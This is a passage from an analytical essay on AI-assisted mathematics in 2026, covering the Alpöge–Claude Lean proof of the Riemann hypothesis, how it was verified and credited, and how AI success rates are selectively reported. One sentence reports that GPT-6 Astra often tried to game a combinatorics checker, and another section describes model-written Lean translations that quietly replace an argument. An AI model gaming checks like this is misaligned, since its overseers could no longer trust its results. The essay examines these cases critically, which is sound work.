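They looked for it among automorphic forms, which are functions with very many symmetries. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into a form for another. Alpöge had been looking for a determinant made directly from such forms, by analogy with the signs in the finite argument. When they found one, it gave multiplicity two, and further theta lifts gave more.

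Claude then proposed studying the primes up to $X$ with a chain of about $\sqrt X$ theta lifts, which means about a million lifts in a row when $X$ is a trillion. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

The choice of $\sqrt X$ has a parallel in Stepanov's method, where the best multiplicity for an arithmetic with *q* elements is about $\sqrt q$. If each lift serves as one unit of multiplicity, $\sqrt X$ is the natural counterpart, and Alpöge also asks what else it could have been. The bolder part of the proposal was to accept a construction that gets longer without limit as *X* grows.

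Claude may have considered a similar idea before. A list of approaches published by Anthropic, apparently from the August work on the zeta function's zeros, includes a "theta tower" with the verdict "no escape". If the two ideas are closely related, Claude had already considered the right kind of object and abandoned it, and the analogy with Stepanov's method later made it work. But the entry is only a few words long, and the two ideas may have little in common besides the name.

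By this stage Alpöge was, in his words, "out of my element", with little mastery of the automorphic forms the proof needed. In the timeline, he therefore paraphrased a summary by Claude for the parts where Claude was the expert, and warned that it might make no sense.

| Step | Who gets the credit in Alpöge's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Stepanov's method in OpenAI's paper | Alpöge | An AI-written note made the same link by 21 October |
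| Argument in finite arithmetic | Alpöge | Zhang has written out the mathematics |
| Choosing the matching situation for whole numbers | Alpöge | None |
| Chain of √*X* theta lifts | Claude | None |
| Technical work on automorphic forms | Mostly Claude | None |
| Formalisation in Lean | Both | Independent checks confirm the proof, but not who wrote it |

### How far mathematicians have got in reading it

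Alpöge published only the Lean code, because the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a far shorter Lean version that rewrote the same argument and proved the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. The original had 17 million. Alpöge had predicted that the proof would shrink quickly.

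A 265-page guide by Rubinstein, also written with AI models, shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to 13 further statements and proves none of them outright. Rubinstein presents it as a work in progress that takes some inputs from the Lean code. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

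The only known candidate for a separate proof is a manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the manuscript has 940 pages and, by Masullo's own account, is far from ready and has a number of problems. A completed proof would show that people could have reached the result without a model, but not how much Alpöge contributed to the proof with Claude.

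In March, Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Williams quotes him and thinks it is too early to say whether the proof's ideas will help elsewhere. Alpöge's account suggests a new connection between Stepanov's method and theta lifts.

### Could anyone else have steered it?

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof depended on extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, as writing that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

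The August work on the zeta function's zeros came closest to a run without an expert. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to prove the full hypothesis and got a partial result. The paper lists Claude as its author and names Alpöge as one of two people who studied the result afterwards. Comparing this work with the November work favours Marcus, but the expert was not the only difference. In August, Claude could not have read OpenAI's October papers, and its main session lasted a day and a half, compared with six weeks for the November work. Alpöge may also have used a stronger version of the model.

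Many other experts had the same starting point. At least five, including Banks, Kerr and Tao, wrote about the Landau–Siegel argument in October, but none of them announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Either they did not see that the argument could lead to a proof, or they lacked the model and computing budget to find one.

The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) raises the same question about Alpöge's whole record in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. Persiflage thinks Alpöge has perhaps been better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but cannot tell how much of this is due to skill and how much to having access to better models and more computing. Persiflage first compared the discovery to taking a book off a shelf, then agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive.

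Liu lists several earlier results that Alpöge obtained with Claude, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed, and a 108-page construction in six-dimensional geometry. Alpöge and colleagues also found Hadamard matrices, which are grids of +1s and −1s with a special balance, for all 12 sizes below 2,000 where none was known. Few mathematicians are experts in all these fields, so deep knowledge of each probably does not explain the successes. Skill in directing models or early access to the best ones could explain them.

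The human contribution also included the ambition to try. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude estimated a 0.05% chance that an effort like this would succeed within 40 days, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A model that gives such low odds would probably not work on the problem for six weeks unless someone told it to. But Sumner, who is not a mathematician, gave a similar instruction in August, so the instruction need not come from one.

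The main argument that later models will not need steering is that the human share of the work is shrinking fast. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Persiflage expects many results of similar importance if the next year brings as much progress as the last.

Both sides could be right, because an expert's directions can save a great deal of computing without being irreplaceable. Suppose Alpöge made three decisions, each among 32 plausible directions. Trying every combination would take up to $32^3$, or 32,768, runs of six weeks each, which no company could afford. A model that could recognise a bad direction after an hour would need a tiny fraction of that computing time. The same advice could therefore be essential in 2026 but save little computing a year later.

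### Experts who came in after the idea, or before it

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points of a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The usual method sorts the links by length and adds each one unless it would close a loop. For a network with *m* links, sorting takes about *m* log *m* steps. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that makes no random choices and whose number of steps is only proportional to *m*.

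Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came within a factor that stays below 5 for any network a computer could store, so the importance of the improvement is almost entirely theoretical.

Khanna, Putterman and Song write that AI generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify and simplify them. They mostly used their expertise after the discovery, whereas Alpöge contributed expertise before Claude's most important step. By their account, AI found a central result in a well-studied field without an expert guiding it. This does not show that Alpöge's steering was unnecessary, because their problem may have been easier for a model than the Riemann hypothesis.

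Both accounts come from the people involved, whose incentives differ. Researchers usually benefit from claiming ideas, so the three who give the credit away are easier to believe. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits from praise for it, while the claim to have chosen the direction helps Alpöge's own reputation. These incentives conflict, which is some reason to trust the account as a whole but little help in deciding how to divide the credit.

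Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa showed how a fluid can develop a singularity when a rough external force acts on it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, extended this approach to smooth forces and to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster, as quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), says they did so "with a great deal of help from LLMs" and credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made the approach possible.

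On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity with no external force. Williams describes this as stronger than OpenAI's September result. Liu calls the proof heavily AI-assisted and says its Lean library has about 600,000 lines. It is harder to tell how much of the proof derives from the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

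### Running it again without Alpöge

Anthropic published transcripts of Sumner's August sessions but does not appear to have published any for the Riemann proof. Transcripts from 6 October to 16 November, when the timeline ends, would show who first mentioned Stepanov, whether Alpöge described the finite argument or Claude worked it out, and what Alpöge had asked just before Claude proposed the chain of lifts. They would also show the directions that led nowhere. If two of 50 analogies Alpöge suggested worked, a program that suggests analogies at random might have done nearly as well, but two out of three would be much harder to match.

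Reruns could show what Claude would have done without Alpöge, which transcripts cannot. Anthropic could give the same version of Claude the same computing budget and only the literature available on 6 October. Some runs would get no mathematical advice, others the hint to look for multiplicity in Stepanov's method, and others both that hint and the finite argument. The smallest hint that led to a proof would show how much expert help the model had needed. Leaving OpenAI's Landau–Siegel paper out of some runs would show how much that paper had helped.

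A later model would be unsuitable because it may have seen the proof during training. A single rerun would be weak evidence. Even if 20 unguided runs all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 14%, since at that rate all 20 would still fail about 5% of the time. Anthropic could also ask other number theorists to direct the same model from the same starting point. If several reached the proof, the work needed an expert but not Alpöge in particular.

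## What proof checkers and human referees contribute

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within days because computers had checked every step. Nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end, and Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this included Alpöge.

Checking can guide a search in progress by showing which attempts are worth building on, and it can certify a finished result.

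| Result | What steered the search | What tested the finished result |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's cap sets | An evaluator | The same evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method | An evaluator | An exact calculation |
| AI co-scientist's drug proposals | Comparisons by a language model | Laboratory experiments, for a few |
| Unit distance construction | The model's own reasoning | Mathematicians |
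| 67.2% bound for the zeta function's zeros | Numerical tests and reviews by subagents | Mathematicians and Lean |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Agents, directed by mathematicians | Lean |
| Riemann proof | Alpöge and Claude | Lean |

Lean was mostly used at the end of the work on the theorems. It can still guide a model writing a formal proof, because it shows which step failed and the model can revise that step and try again. Alpöge and Claude may also have used Lean to test ideas earlier, but outsiders cannot tell without transcripts.

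Until recently, formalisation was too slow for most research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's models produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a guide to claims that a proof "is checked in Lean". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask, especially when AI wrote the code:

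1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Small details can change a statement's meaning. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so all three can be 0. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. Accidentally making a statement too easy is more dangerous because a model can then prove it.

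Some statements also need long definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, using about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and he thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof is evidence because a mistake in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false.

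Lean has to process all of the code to compile it, which can be difficult in practice. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question matters because code can redefine a familiar term so that a famous theorem becomes trivial. A tool called Comparator guards against this by checking that the code proves exactly the statement given in a separate file that people can read.

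The fourth question concerns Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Lean accepted it because, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one part of certain nested definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to prove "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

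The false proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker, because the week-old version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. An up-to-date version would have rejected it.

Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-6 Astra often tried to game the checker that Cainelli and colleagues wrote for their combinatorics problems.

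### Checking the Riemann proof in a day

Alpöge's Lean proof contained 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to explain them. It was 17 million lines long, almost seven times the length of Mathlib. He released it on 20 November. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to each of Buzzard's first three questions and found no sign of an exploited bug.

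The statement was the easy part because Mathlib already contained it, and experts had examined it before anyone had a proof. The statement is that if $\zeta(s)=0$, then *s* has real part 1/2, unless *s* is a negative even integer or 1. The zeta function is also zero at the negative even integers, but the Riemann hypothesis does not concern those zeros. The function has no finite value at 1, but Lean assigns it one, so the statement has to exclude that point.

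Volunteers found another way to test the statement. They combined the proof with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than

$$e^{\gamma}\,n\log\log n,$$

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The inequality does not mention the zeta function or complex numbers, so it is much easier to see that its Lean version says the right thing.

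Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps. Volunteers also wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. A text search found no uses of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Several checkers then accepted the proof. Rubinstein used nanoda to check the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the final theorems depend on. Two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs of their own reliability. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, and using it protects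 against bugs in the software that runs con-leche.

Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche and the proof of its reliability under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, so a checker written by Claude helped to certify a proof that Claude had helped to find. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel and nanoda, both written by people, also checked the proof.

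The certification came before all the checks had finished. Lean's own checker had replayed all the files, but on 22 November its kernels were still checking the exported proof, and Buzzard was waiting for Comparator to finish. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels in a full Comparator run later accepted Anthropic's shorter version of the proof after five hours, which removed most of the remaining doubt.

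### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Alpöge published no written proof, so readers had only the Lean code to check. OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two contain different arguments (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026).

This can happen because a model that translates a proof into Lean usually succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result. It can correct a mistake in the original or replace the whole argument, and Lean checks only whether the new version proves the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that

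$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{for } x\ge -1.$$

GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at *x* = 0. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, but this did not make the original argument correct.

The Navier–Stokes paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation, and the Lean code proves a weaker version of that bound. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses *m* + 5. Both proofs split the functions into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink at least as fast as the inverse cube of the frequency, which is enough for a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a fifth extra derivative to make them shrink as fast as the inverse fourth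 power.

A second mismatch is in the bound on a fluid pressure term. The paper's bound uses only the size of a difference between two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and it comes from a different argument.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main theorem, since the Lean proof reaches it without the paper's stronger bounds. The mismatches could mislead mathematicians who reuse an intermediate result from the paper because they assume Lean has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs ordinary peer review, but they do not claim it is wrong. OpenAI does not appear to have replied. In its code repository, it promises formalisations of the paper's "results", which need not mean the same proofs.

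Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text might define a number as the smallest one with some property, and no program can always determine whether any number has that property. If none does, Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0, and the code still compiles without warning. A translation can go wrong this way, but the theorem is about a program that never fails on any text, so it does not show that translating a particular proof is difficult.

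Faithful translation has also failed on ordinary textbooks. In spring 2026 Meta announced Lean versions of material from 26 textbooks. Jack McCarthy, a reader, examined one for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and found that none of the formalised statements was accurate. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn that a badly run effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

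### What the October certificates cover

By Buzzard's count on 12 November, about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 250 that could have a full certificate. Nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on them, though he had no reason to expect failures.

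One of the incomplete cases is a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the conjecture without restrictions, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture.

OpenAI had withdrawn three papers by then because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because more than half of the papers had no code and the three withdrawals count as a single case if the same error affected all three. The better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean would have rejected a proof broken by a wrong sign.

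Machine-checked proofs still cover less than the papers they accompany. In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI addressed the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the sphere's standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many.

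### Making proofs readable

Human readers added two things to OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result that a Lean certificate would not have provided. The nine mathematicians' companion paper separated the known tools from the step that seemed new, and Sawin's own paper supplied the exponent that the proof had left unspecified.

The Riemann proof is much harder to read. Rubinstein's guide grew by about 100 pages in a day. It now works through the simplest case in full and lists the published theorems that the Lean code uses. But much of the difficulty is in the statements the guide leaves unproved, so it is more an outline of the proof than a substitute for it.

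*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three results announced on 20 November according to how far people had "digested" them.

| Result | State of the proof on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Singularity in the Euler equations without an external force | A paper that people can read, and a Lean proof |
| Singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force | A rough paper with a broadly clear strategy, and a Lean proof |
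| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | A Lean proof only |

Tao could already describe the strategy behind the Navier–Stokes result, which was to compute an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. He could say only which areas of mathematics the Riemann proof seemed to draw on. All three results have Lean proofs, so the ranking reflects how well they are understood rather than how certain they are.

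Formalisation can also help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is." However, people guided that project, and readers of a formal proof written by AI don't get the same help unless they rework the proof themselves.

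### The checker's share of the credit

Suppose that one in a thousand announced proofs of a famous conjecture is correct. A referee who approves every correct proof and one in ten wrong ones would approve about 101 of every thousand, so an approved proof would have only a 1% chance of being correct. With a checker that accepts one in a million wrong proofs, the chance would be 99.9%. Adding checkers helps only if they do not fail on the same proofs, and two checkers accepted the Collatz "disproof".

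The reliability of the Riemann proof comes mostly from Lean, but also from the people who wrote and examined Mathlib's definitions and those who ran the checks. Without Lean, the proof might still have existed as 250,000 pages of prose, but nobody would have had a good reason to believe it. As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, Lean contributed little to the ideas. The evaluator in FunSearch did contribute to the discovery, because the search could not have found its cap sets without the scores.

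### Whether an unread proof counts as understanding

Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and for how reliably it supports science. On that view, a certified proof is a major contribution even if nobody has read it, because other researchers can safely build on the theorem.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but considers his belief "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that he does not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. This is a very high standard, since mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not read, although they can usually ask someone who has read those proofs.

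Bastounis and colleagues would like to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but say that much of its interest comes from the hope that the ideas in a proof will help with other problems. Since OpenAI's weaker October theorem already covered most results that had depended on the hypothesis, the ideas in the full proof may matter more than the extra certainty.

Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He did not expect the answer to change weather forecasting or other practical uses of the equations, so most of the problem's value would come from what mathematicians learned while solving it. Researchers soon simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which gives some reason for optimism.

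But few of OpenAI's hundreds of October results will attract that much attention. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it and to say which steps are new, and that OpenAI neglected this duty. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes academic credit for explanations that make the ideas behind a proof seem natural, of the kind traditionally given for new proofs. That would give mathematicians more reason to turn certified proofs into ones that others can understand.

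## How problems were chosen and how many attempts failed

Most announcements leave out the problems that the model failed to solve, even though those failures matter for judging how good it is at research. A Lean certificate contains no information about them either.

Suppose a model is suited to 50 of 1,000 open problems, and solves 40% of those and 1% of the rest. A company that tries all 1,000 gets about 30 solutions, a success rate of 3%. If it tries only the 50 suitable problems, the rate is 40%. If it tries all 1,000 and publishes only the solutions, readers see about 30 problems, all of them solved.

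Choosing promising problems is legitimate. Mathematicians do it too, and they rarely publish their failures. But a success rate means little to readers who don't know how the problems were chosen. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao turns the claim that AI can do research into a template, with the word "some" in place of the tools, cost, human supervision, tasks and success rate. Nobody can test the claim until those details are filled in.

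### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372 of them, or 9.3%, in its October release. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those it posed. In another 27% of the 372, the model solved only special cases.

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the 4,000 problems. If it took every open problem it could find, 9.3% is a rough estimate of the model's success rate on open problems in general. If it first removed the ones that looked hopeless, that estimate is too high. The 9.3% is also a share of problems rather than runs, so the success rate per run is lower if the model tried some problems several times.

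Leech and colleagues point out that 9.3% is well below the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The 45% figure probably comes from a chart that OpenAI published with its Navier–Stokes proof in September. According to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, the chart showed the internal model solving up to nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems, about three times GPT-6 Astra's best result.

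Both figures apparently describe the same model, so most of the difference must come from the problems and the effort spent on them. The selected set may have been easier, and the 48%, which was the model's highest score, may have required much more computing per problem than the October runs. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the list of problems and the computing budget.

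They cannot rerun the test either. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but not this request.

### Ten results and no count

OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, calls the ten results "a selection". eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems, without saying how many.

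Ten solutions could have come from 20 problems or from 1,000. The September chart allows a very rough guess. If GPT-6 Astra solves about 16% of selected open problems, a third of the internal model's 48%, it would have tried about 60 problems to solve ten. The true number could easily be several times higher, because the long-stalled August problems may have been harder than the ones in the chart.

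According to OpenAI's announcement, the tokens for all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. Willison mistook the $2,000 for the limit on each solution. At $200 per attempt, the company could have failed on another 200 problems for about $40,000.

### First Proof

The simplest protection against selective reporting is for someone else to choose the problems. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered all ten but kept the answers private, so no model could have learned them in training. They released encrypted answers and decrypted them on 13 February, after giving everyone about a week to try the questions.

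The organisers had first tried the questions on two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The companies' internal systems later did far better than public models, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. OpenAI estimates in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. The company had initially counted a sixth, but withdrew it after experts found that the proof was wrong. Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia had solved six problems without human help, though the experts it consulted disagreed about one.

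The rules barred mathematical help from people, but the organisers did not enforce them. OpenAI describes its supervision as limited. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, which comes close to expert guidance. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training, and the company tried successive versions. An early version solved two problems and later ones solved at least three more. The score of five therefore reflects staff involvement and repeated attempts as well as the model's own work.

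Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much people had contributed. For the second round, in June, they ran every test themselves. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems, using only publicly available models and with no human involvement after the start. Thirty mathematicians refereed the anonymised answers, with at least two reports on each.

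The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem, and three scaffolds built by university teams. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an acceptable answer, meaning one that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system got six or seven right, according to Scientific American. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. For a problem about random differential equations, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

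Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems cost $117. The most expensive scaffold, from the University of California, Los Angeles, used the same model and cost $4,799. The organisers conclude that a scaffold can improve a model's mathematics, but at a substantial cost.

Ten problems are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A system with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% could plausibly solve seven of them. The score also depends on how the organisers chose the problems. They looked for ones that cheaper models could not solve in 30 minutes, and dropped two whose answers followed from published work. Keeping those two and counting them as solved would have raised the score only from 70% to 75% (nine out of 12).

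More importantly, First Proof used only problems with a known proof of at most eight pages. An open problem may have no short proof, or no proof at all, so a model that scores 70% on First Proof could solve a much smaller share of open problems.

The organisers planned a third round for August to October 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

### A random sample of conjectures

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tested models on unsolved problems. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026, drew 200 of the papers at random and took one conjecture from each. Three OpenAI models then tried the conjectures in turn. The second and third models received only the conjectures that were still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts at them.

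| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed proofs | Proposed counterexamples | Share resolved | Median cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 41% | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 22% | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 18% | $1.71 |

Together the models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. A new copy of the same model checked each answer and accepted about 105 (84%). No expert has checked the answers, and a copy of a model may make the same mistakes as the original. Jenne and colleagues therefore warn against reading these numbers as rates of newly solved problems.

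Some of the counterexamples were correct but so simple that the conjectures' authors had probably meant to exclude them, even though the prompt told the models to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a network with a single point. The reviewing model rated about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Five of the six from the last round needed a less obvious construction.

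A random sample prevents researchers from choosing favourable problems, but it consists mostly of problems that few people have tried to solve. This is probably why about half of these conjectures appeared to be resolved for a dollar or two each, while OpenAI's stronger model got results on only 9.3% of what Leech and colleagues call major open problems.

A collection of unsolved problems described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* addresses this weakness. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board reviewed how notable they were. Even in the lowest category, a problem must be at least ten years old, and two independent teams must have worked on it. A program must also be able to check the answer, which makes referees unnecessary but excludes most problems that call for a proof.

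The combinatorics problems that Cainelli and colleagues collected are another list fixed by outsiders, and OpenAI's ten genuine solutions cover a third of them.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The most detailed public account of failures comes from Google DeepMind. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Aletheia's checker, also based on a language model, accepted answers to 212 of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how mathematicians judged these answers.

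| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer passed Aletheia's own checker | 488 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Of the 200 answers that mathematicians could grade, 68.5% were wrong. Most of the correct ones were worthless because the problem as written was not the one Erdős had in mind, and was often trivial. Sometimes Erdős or the website had left out a condition. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings, and Aletheia, which had not received the website's definitions, picked the wrong one.

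The five new answers are 0.7% of the 700 problems. Only two settled a whole problem, and one of those followed immediately from published results. The other three each answered one part of a multi-part problem. The experts thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

Finding out whether an answer was new took longer than checking whether it was right. Feng and colleagues at one point had nine apparently new answers, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted specialists. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives four new answers and nine old ones, and Liu also gives four new ones. The count is presumably lower because someone later found an earlier solution to the fifth.

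People sometimes quote the result as 13 out of 700, adding the eight known answers to the five new ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) argues that this is not a success rate for proofs, because finding an old paper is a different task from proving something. The denominator of 700 is also doubtful, because "open" on the website means roughly that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none.

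Feng and colleagues published the failures on Terence Tao's advice. They argue that evidence for AI speeding up science is often one-sided, because it includes the time saved when a model succeeds but leaves out the hours people spend checking wrong answers and looking for earlier solutions. Their success rate is easier to believe because it reflects badly on their employer's product.

### Were the targets easy?

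Erdős posed thousands of questions, and most of those on Bloom's website are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields. Bloom had also collected the problems and worked out sensible versions of the unclear ones. The problems range from minor puzzles to famous conjectures, so a model of almost any ability can solve some of them.

Many of the problems had also attracted little attention, and as of January 2026 it was fair to criticise them as easy targets. Feng and colleagues think that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could easily have settled any of them. Liu similarly reports that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. That month The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil* cited Tao's estimate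 that AI could solve only one to two per cent of open problems.

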